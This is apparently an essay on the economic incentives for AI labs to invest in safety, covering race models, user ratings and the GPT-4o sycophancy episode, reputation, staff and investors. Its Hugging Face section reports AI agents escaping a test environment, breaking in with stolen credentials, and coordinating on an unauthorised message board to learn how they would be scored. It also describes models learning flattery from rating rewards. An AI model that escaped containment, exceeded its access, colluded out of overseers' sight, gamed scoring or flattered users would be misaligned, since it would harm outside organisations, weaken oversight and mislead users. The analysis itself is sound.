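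Suppose one of the three labs considers leaving. If it stays, it has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize of 60, and its expected payoff is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28. If it leaves, the other two carry on with a 35% risk of catastrophe, and its expected payoff is −35. It therefore stays, although all three labs would get 0 if none of them raced. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda gives the same reason: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

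In this example, a lab would do better to leave if doing so reduced the risk by more than 12 percentage points. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for a more pessimistic conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing at all because it enters every player's payoff and cancels out. With three labs, the size would cancel out completely only if one lab's departure left the risk unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a small lab far behind the leaders, but not for one of the few at the front.

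In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. In an industry below the critical size, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms can spend on safety as well as speed. Above that size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few labs. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The model also supports the case for a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because private labs would respond by being more careful.

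### How much risk comes from racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the problem. In Gan's model, labs race because they compete for commercial leadership and because each lab considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality.

Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. The danger rises with the AI's capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore helps if safety research continues in the meantime, but without new safety knowledge it can prolong exposure to a dangerous system.

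In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe during that time is 75%. A shared limit on research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1%. If every lab instead had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, with no limit on speed, the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

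These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. Gan then sets the strength of competition in the model so that labs choose that share. The finding that competition causes most of the racing therefore follows partly from the assumption. The finding also varies with the level of risk. By Gan's averages, competition for leadership accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only 44% when that chance is 25%.

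### Whether one lab can slow down alone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about commitments because if one company can convincingly promise to move more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partially, so restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs.

Gan finds that openness could have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But labs publish late and keep some of their research secret.

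A lab may also not know whether its rivals have slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. A firm compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with the risk of a disaster that would end them. Suppose progress would add 3% a month to its profits. If the risk of disaster is 1% a month, the firm continues. If the risk is 4%, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead.

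In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk becomes far too high. If they find out only after a long delay, they may race until there is a disaster, because a firm that stops gives up profits without making its rival stop. Whether firms stop in time therefore depends as much on monitoring as on good intentions. The model assumes that a firm that has stopped can never restart, so it is of little use for understanding short pauses like OpenAI's two weeks in 2026, which cost a lab much less than stopping permanently.

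In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies describe the same pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and ask for tools to slow the whole industry together.

### Which harms the models cover

*Market Incentives* covers harms that come back to the business using the AI, such as bad advice that drives away a travel agency's customers. It therefore applies to spending on reliability, and to spending on resistance to prompt injection to the extent that attacks hurt the business itself. The race models cover a catastrophe that would ruin the labs along with everyone else, so they are relevant to aligning and containing the most capable systems. The same lab can face both kinds of incentive. Its customers may pay for training that makes a chatbot more reliable, while the race discourages the lab from spending an extra month testing its next model.

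Neither kind of economic model covers harms to strangers that the lab would survive, such as a criminal using its AI to break into a hospital's computers. The lab's owners would share the losses from a global catastrophe, but they do not share these. For such harms, a lab that cares only about profit has less reason to spend on safety than in any of these models, unless the harm would hurt the lab through its reputation, the courts or regulation.

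## User ratings, usage data and surveys as feedback

A lab can learn what users want without waiting for its sales figures. Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which is what people's choices show about their wants, and stated preference, which is what people say they want. Someone who cancels a subscription after a data leak reveals a preference for privacy, while someone who tells a pollster that privacy matters states one. Choices are more convincing because people give something up when they choose, which they don't have to do when they answer a question. But choices can be hard to interpret, since people cancel subscriptions for many reasons, and statements can cover anything, including products that nobody sells yet.

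### How labs compare versions of a model

In an A/B test, a lab gives a new version of a model to a small random group of users and compares them with users of the old version. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be a coincidence must come from the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Usage data can include retention, the share of users who are still using the product after a set time. A thumbs-up is a stated opinion, but it is about an answer the user has just received, so it is less hypothetical than most survey replies.

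A/B tests are better than prices in one respect, because they can isolate one safeguard and show within days how users respond to it, whereas a $20 subscription covers a bundle of features. A lab can therefore use them to rank options at the margin, which few other substitutes for a price allow.

However, the tests work best for common events. If users give a thumbs-up to 50% of the answers they rate from the old model and 51% from the new one, a lab needs about 39,000 ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If a safeguard halves the rate of a serious harm, from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 200,000, the lab needs about 4.7 million conversations for each version to have the same chance of detecting the change. A large lab could manage this, since 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, according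 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But someone would also have to recognise the harm when it happened, and users may well give dangerous advice a thumbs-up.

Labs also use ratings to train their models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and the lab scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI, these signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight the lab gives each signal affects what the model learns.

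### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

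OpenAI's first explanation, on 29 April, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May, it added that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, so how much of the problem came from the ratings remains uncertain.

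Even when user ratings are a useful signal, a model can learn to flatter if they make up too much of its reward. In an invented example, a user wants to quit their job tomorrow and put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the same scores put the flattering answer ahead by 0.72 to 0.68, so the model learns to flatter.

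Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Experienced staff also chat with each new model before launch. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

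OpenAI therefore had to choose between positive signals from users and the unease of a few testers. It followed the user signals and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test may have accurately measured what users liked during a short trial, but OpenAI was wrong to treat this as evidence that the model was good for them.

The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. Users would be able to choose among several default personalities, which would help those who dislike flattery but might also help others get more of it.

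User feedback had helped to create the problem, but it may also have helped to expose it, because it was among the evidence that OpenAI monitored during the weekend after the release. The company could undo the update within days, but not any decisions that users had made on the model's advice.

### Whether users prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

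In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in a further 804 people, who read made-up conflicts and single AI replies. The version published in *Science* (2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

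The comparison in the live experiment was rather extreme. One version of GPT-4o took the participants' side, while the researchers had told the other to treat their actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants might have liked a balanced version just as much as the one that took their side.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, more than the third expected by chance, but nearly half the participants preferred one of the others. People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

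Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 people the kinds of decisions that economists study, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final choice, some chatted with an ordinary AI model, some with one told to be more sycophantic, and some with none. If flattery distorts decisions, people who start out leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to an AI.

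The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But it brought people's choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made their answers somewhat more accurate in tasks that had a right answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the AI to push choices apart. The AI probably had these effects because even its slanted answers contained information that users had not considered. The more sycophantic model had a weaker moderating effect, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this is weak.

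These findings can be reconciled if users like a moderate amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model, about as sycophantic as the average of 54 others on the market, with a more extreme version. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering version, which behaved much like commercial models, with a less flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best. If so, user feedback would deter a lab from making its models much more sycophantic, but also from making them less so. The subject may matter too, since people are more inclined to justify themselves when discussing a quarrel with a friend than when forecasting the stock market.

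Users may prefer more flattery than is good for them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of what one already believes.

Users can recognise strong flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. But when Cheng and colleagues asked for general impressions, participants called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as the critical one. A thumbs-up button is closer to a request for a general impression, so to learn about flattery, a lab probably has to ask users about it directly.

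An average rating also combines the ratings of people who want different things. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who complained that it was useless for analysis because it accepted every correction, and others who valued its validation as emotional support in difficult times. If both groups rate the same model, the lab may see only a middling score.

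### What users say they would pay for

Surveys can measure demand for one feature at a time. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 1,989 Americans, varying the features of made-up products independently, as in the earlier experiment on privacy. The AI's purpose affected demand most, with practical uses the most popular and romance the least. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand.

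Respondents thought other people were more interested in these products than they themselves were, and the gap was widest for the least popular uses. Ash and colleagues interpret this as a sign that stigma leads people to understate how much they want an AI companion. If they are right, a lab that relied on surveys would underestimate demand for products on which users may become emotionally dependent. Usage data would correct this error but would not show whether the dependence was good for users.

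For privacy, the gap between words and actions runs in the opposite direction. In the survey behind *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, more than 80% of 1,999 users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The paper attributes this gap to ignorance rather than shallow concern, because roughly 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who did know used more privacy tools. But people who already meant to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy.

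Users seem to value privacy more when a task is sensitive. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. A lab could use figures like these to decide where to offer stronger privacy first.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. The researchers also asked how willing participants were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to give a chatbot access to personal data in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. Willingness averaged 25 for email and 61 for chatbot history, although participants considered their chats more sensitive than their email. A lab that asked only about sensitivity would therefore have misjudged which data people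 were more willing to trade.

There is less evidence about safeguards for users in distress. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. Mental-health crises came up in a small but significant share of real conversations, and the apps often failed to recognise them or respond properly. In an experiment, consumers reacted badly to risky and unhelpful replies. A lab could therefore get useful feedback by showing people its model's replies to users in crisis. Ratings from users in crisis might be less informative, since those users may not want the protection.

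Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, found in a small survey of 123 people that frequent users saw less risk in chatbots and trusted them more. Experience may have reassured these users, or worried people may have stayed away. Either way, a lab that counts every rating equally will hear mostly from people who see little danger, because they use the product most. The researchers did not ask about malicious use because they considered its harms to be outside a person's own interactions with a chatbot.

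These experiments estimate the price users put on privacy, but not on protecting other people. There seems to be no published experiment on how much users would pay for a safeguard that, for example, stops an AI model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

*PRISM-X* (2026) describes a way to measure what a model is worth to users by having them bid real money. Participants talk to four AI models and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one model at random. Anyone whose bid for that model at least matches the cost of providing it buys the subscription at cost, and anyone who bid less gets nothing. The bid determines whether a person buys but not the price, so people have no reason to bid more or less than the subscription is worth to them.

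Researchers could use this method to compare two models that differ only in one safeguard. If the average user bid $5.00 a week for the model with weapons screening and $4.90 for the one without, the screening would be worth ten cents a week to that user. The lab would then know whether it could recover the cost from users. But it would not know how much the screening was worth to everyone else, who received 95% of the benefit in the earlier classifier example. To learn that, someone would have to survey the public, including people who never use AI, and estimate how much harm the screening prevents.

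### Whether better measures can repair the signal

Defenders of user feedback can reply that the GPT-4o episode shows only that OpenAI asked at the wrong time. The user who quits their job for the restaurant may love the AI's encouragement at the time and regret it a year later. If the lab asked again then, the user would prefer the candid answer. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows this reasoning.

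Delayed ratings should help when a model harms the user and the user eventually notices. But a lab that waits a year for the results will probably have replaced the model by then. Users will also have had hundreds of other conversations and may not remember which advice caused the trouble. The users the model harmed most may have stopped using it or may not answer the survey.

Sometimes collecting ratings later makes no difference. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right. Someone who loses a friend because they refused to apologise may still blame the friend a year later and give the AI the top rating for its support.

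Retention has a similar problem. Users may return to an AI because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and a lab can't tell which from a higher return rate. The lab could ask users whether their time with the model was well spent, but people who want a flattering model back will probably say yes.

Expert review can catch problems that users do not notice. Some of OpenAI's testers felt the GPT-4o update was off, even though the ratings were good. Experts can also examine rare situations, such as a conversation with a suicidal user, that would hardly affect an average rating. They are less able to judge how much safety work is enough. A tester can tell that a model flatters too much, but not whether removing the last of the flattery is worth another month's delay. Reviewers may also work for the company that wants to launch the model, and their objections are easier to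 dismiss than numerical results.

### When users want what harms others

All these measures come from users, which is a serious limitation when a user wants something that harms somebody else. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people who make sexual images of others without their consent. Suppose a company tests two versions of an image editor, one that refuses to undress people in photographs and one that complies. The version that complies would probably produce more images, get better ratings and bring more users back, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in this result.

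If 2% of a million users make such images and each of them targets three people, there would be 60,000 victims, and the test would count none of them. Asking the users again after a year would not help, because they got what they wanted and may still be pleased with it, and high user satisfaction can even be a warning sign for this kind of harm.

Cheng and colleagues measured a milder version of the same problem. Their participants discussed quarrels with another person, who might have been owed an apology. The sycophantic AI mentioned that person and their point of view less often than the critical AI did. Participants rated the sycophantic AI higher, but were less inclined to make amends after talking to it. The experiment recorded only their intentions, so it doesn't show how many friendships suffered.

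Expert reviewers would easily spot the problem with the image editor if the company told them to consider the people in the photographs. User feedback would never lead the company to give that instruction, and would count against any reviewer who followed it.

The company could also collect complaints from people who are not its customers. If the permissive version drew complaints ten times as often as the version with the safeguard, the company would have a rough measure of what the safeguard prevents. But complaints arrive after the images have spread, and many victims never find out that the images exist or which company's software produced them. The company also has no financial reason to act on a complaint unless bad publicity, a court or a regulator makes ignoring it expensive.

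## Reputation among users, staff and investors

Bad publicity can give a company a financial reason to protect people who are not its customers. An image editor that makes fake nude pictures of strangers may please its users and still lose its maker business once newspapers write about the victims. Economists treat a reputation as an asset, consisting of the future business that a firm can expect while people think well of it and that bad conduct puts at risk. A lab also depends on the good opinion of its staff, who can resign, and its investors, who can put their money elsewhere.

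### When a reputation is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep promises about quality that no court can enforce. In their model, buyers cannot check quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards and tell everyone else at no cost. A firm that passes off poor goods as good ones makes an extra profit once and never sells at the higher price again. If honest dealing earns the firm $1 million a year more than it could make elsewhere, that income is worth $20 million today at an interest rate of 5%, so the firm stays honest unless cheating once would bring in more.

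A firm whose price only just covers its costs will therefore cheat even if every buyer is sure to hear of it, because it has no future profit to lose. Reputation works only if buyers pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, so a price war between labs would weaken its effect.

The public does not always learn that an AI lab has neglected a safeguard, so the model needs one addition, the chance of discovery. A safeguard then pays for itself if

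yearly chance of discovery × loss of future profit > yearly cost of the safeguard.

The classifier in the earlier example cost $200 million a year. If leaving it out carried a 5% yearly chance of a public scandal, the scandal would have to cost the lab more than $4 billion for reputation alone to justify the classifier. If scandals could still happen with the classifier in place, only the reduction in the chance would count. If the classifier lowered the chance from 5% to 2%, for example, the scandal would have to cost more than about $6.7 billion.

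These sums are small beside the value of a leading lab. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, which makes $4 billion 0.3% of the company's value. Investors pay such a price mostly for profits they expect in later years, so a lab's reputation is worth enough to matter if misconduct really drives business away.

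A lab can also reduce its expected loss by making discovery less likely, which may be cheaper than the safeguard. If tighter secrecy cut the chance of discovery from 5% to 1%, the classifier would pay for itself only if a scandal cost at least $20 billion.

### The ChatGPT uninstalls of February 2026

Users had an occasion to punish OpenAI late on Friday, 27 February 2026, when it agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems shortly after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of what followed. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday from the day before, and over the first four days they averaged three times their daily level of the previous month. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude app doubled in two days, rising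 by 37% on Friday and by another 51% on Saturday. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart and stayed there into the following week.

A rise in uninstalls does not show how many people left unless the usual number of uninstalls is known. The number of people using ChatGPT is more informative. Lee reports that US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week. Most of the fall was presumably the usual weekend dip. On Monday, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose by 3%.

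Claude's gains could look large without hurting OpenAI much. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its audience.

Three months later, ChatGPT had a smaller share of a much larger market. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) puts ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users at 46.4% on 31 May, down from more than 50% at the start of the year. Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. ChatGPT's monthly app users had still grown by 62% in a year, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), while Claude's had grown by 640% from a far lower base.

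The Pentagon deal is only one possible cause of the lost share. ChatGPT's rivals were already gaining on it before the deal. Figures from another analytics firm, Apptopia, reported by Fortune (2026), show Gemini's share of the app market rising from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2% in about a year. Pearl mentions that ChatGPT had also begun to show advertisements and that OpenAI was turning its attention to business customers. Claude had recently added a memory import feature, which may have made switching easier. A Sensor Tower analyst cited by TechSpot attributes the rivals' growth to better models as well as to sentiment.

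The boycott campaign QuitGPT says 4 million people have joined it. Even if that count is right and all of them stopped using ChatGPT, they would be 0.4% of its billion monthly users. The deal probably did some lasting damage, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other causes, and the damage was too small to stop ChatGPT's growth.

Users were also not judging which model was safer. Singh (2026) reports in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal limits what customers may do with a model, but it does not show whether the model resists jailbreaks or stays inside its test environment. Users may also have overestimated Anthropic's distance from the military. Pearl calls the company's folk-hero reputation "somewhat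 unearned", and TechSpot cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

The protest affected OpenAI's conduct. Within days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company was working with the Pentagon to rule out domestic surveillance. TechSpot considers the promised safeguards full of loopholes. Still, few other signals could have produced any response over a weekend. It helped that the issue was easy to understand and in the news, and that a rival had publicly taken the opposite position.

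### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI had a failure of technical safety that was at least as newsworthy. During a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

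OpenAI then let two outside groups investigate, the safety organisation Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would be scored. By October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access connected with its systems, though a notification did not always mean that anyone had seen confidential data.

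An attack on another company has a good chance of becoming public because the victim may notice it first, as Hugging Face did. A lab could more easily keep the failure secret if its agents broke into only its own computers. Reputation therefore gives a lab a stronger reason to prevent escapes that reach outsiders than escapes that stay within its own systems, although an internal escape may lead to an external one.

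The disclosure had no visible effect on OpenAI's consumer business. In July to September, the quarter of the intrusion, ChatGPT overtook TikTok to become the world's highest-earning app for the first time, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). It also ranked first in the US, Japan, Britain, France and Brazil. Netpeak's *Business Apps in the US* (2026) estimates that Americans installed ChatGPT about 3 million times in August and Claude about 1.8 million times. Without a comparable count for June, this shows only that ChatGPT was still ahead.

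Figures for OpenAI's total revenue come from unnamed sources and conflict. The Paypers, drawing on Reuters, cites a source who said OpenAI told investors in the autumn that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Growth had reportedly accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. OpenAI declined to comment on the first report. It was raising money at the time and had reason to let investors hear about fast growth.

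OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, presents itself as the more careful company but had a weaker quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous three months, a slowdown by Anthropic's standards. He blames unpopular models, data retention rules that put off customers, and the strength of Astra. If he is right, customers were choosing mainly by quality and convenience. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic also had security incidents to disclose that summer, so customers shocked by the news from OpenAI had no obviously safer lab to turn to.

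OpenAI might also have grown faster without the intrusion. If the scandal permanently cost it 1% of $50 billion in annual revenue, and a fifth of the lost revenue would have been profit, OpenAI would lose $100 million a year, which at 5% interest is worth $2 billion today. That is half the loss that would justify the $200 million classifier, so a permanent loss of 2% of revenue would justify it. With revenue growing by billions every month or two, nobody outside OpenAI could detect a loss of 1% or 2%, and OpenAI itself would struggle to. Reputation may therefore give a lab a real incentive to spend on safety but very little help in deciding how much to spend.

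### When one lab's accident hurts them all

After some accidents, people blame the technology instead of the company. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses future sales. The firm at fault then bears only part of the damage, as a polluter does.

Suppose there are four labs of equal size, and an accident at any of them would cost the industry $12 billion in future profit. A $200 million safeguard would remove a 5% yearly chance of such an accident. It would save the industry $600 million a year on average, so it is worth having. But if the public blames all AI companies equally, each lab loses only $3 billion from the accident. A lab would then spend $200 million on the safeguard to save itself an average of $150 million, so it would leave the safeguard out. If the public blamed only the lab responsible, that lab would lose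 the full $12 billion, so it would buy the safeguard.

Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its initial public offering that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models had caused no harm (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic cannot remove that risk by spending more on its own safeguards, so it can only try to make its rivals more careful.

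Shared reputation could therefore explain why the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for regulation and independent testing of the whole industry. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the analyst Harrison Rolfes offers a less flattering explanation. He thinks the large labs want to win over investors before selling shares to the public, and that presenting themselves as the safest bet builds a "moat" against smaller competitors. Both motives lead to the same speeches, so better evidence of the labs' motive would be whether they support rules that burden them more than their smaller rivals.

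Blame was easy to assign in the two episodes of 2026. Only OpenAI had signed the deal that set off the February protest, and within days of the break-in at Hugging Face it was clear whose agents had done it. Blame may be harder to assign after a catastrophe. If someone used several AI models to build a weapon, investigators might never establish which model's help had been decisive, and governments would probably restrict all of them.

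### What staff know and what they can do

Employees can see things that customers never will, such as a test that the lab cut short or a training run that nobody monitored, and they see them before any harm occurs. A lab that loses its employees' trust may lose people it cannot easily replace. thezvi estimates that Anthropic earned over $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, so thirty employees correspond to $200 million in revenue, as much as the classifier costs. Most of that revenue would continue without any particular thirty people, but losing a few leading researchers could cost the lab far more per person than that average.

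Staff have raised concerns by signing the Pacing the Frontier statement and by resigning. The signatories risked little individually, and their appeal addressed the whole industry without specifying what any one lab should change. Employees who resign give up more. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and publicly called for a pause in development. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned later that month and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's optimism had become dangerous.

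Soon after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The summer's security incidents also created pressure for this step, so the resignation may have contributed little. The Associated Press reports that the companies used Coxon's post to advertise their own caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns and advised Coxon before the resignation, believes that the companies' talk of safety is weakening the political will to act. A resignation also removes a cautious person from the lab, and if worried employees keep leaving, pressure from staff weakens over time.

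At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He says the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies.

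OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' open letter described. It says the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It also says it is completing contracts with outside safety assessors and agrees with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping its models monitorable.

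Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A lab may legitimately keep secrets, including from evaluators who also work with its rivals. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders, because nobody outside the investigation knows what was permitted and what was a violation. Cautious employees make discovery less likely, which, under the reputation condition, gives the lab less financial reason to fund safeguards that the public cannot see. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce this effect without exposing trade secrets.

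Employees also own shares. The Paypers expects Anthropic's stock market listing to make paper millionaires of thousands of current and former staff. Some may feel freer to resign once they can sell. Those still waiting for their shares have a reason to avoid anything that would lower the price, including an embarrassing disclosure.

### What investors reward

Investors could in principle give labs a reason to respond to everyone else's concerns about safety. If investors expected neglect of safety to lead to lost customers, lawsuits or a ban, they would also expect lower profits, and the share price would fall, perhaps long before any accident. But the market worried about the prospect of caution when the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace of development in September 2026. Marketplace reports that shares linked to the construction of AI infrastructure took a "momentary tumble".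 These were shares in suppliers, whose sales depend on how fast the labs expand, so the fall does not show what investors thought of safer labs. Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that more work on AI security could even increase demand for computing power.

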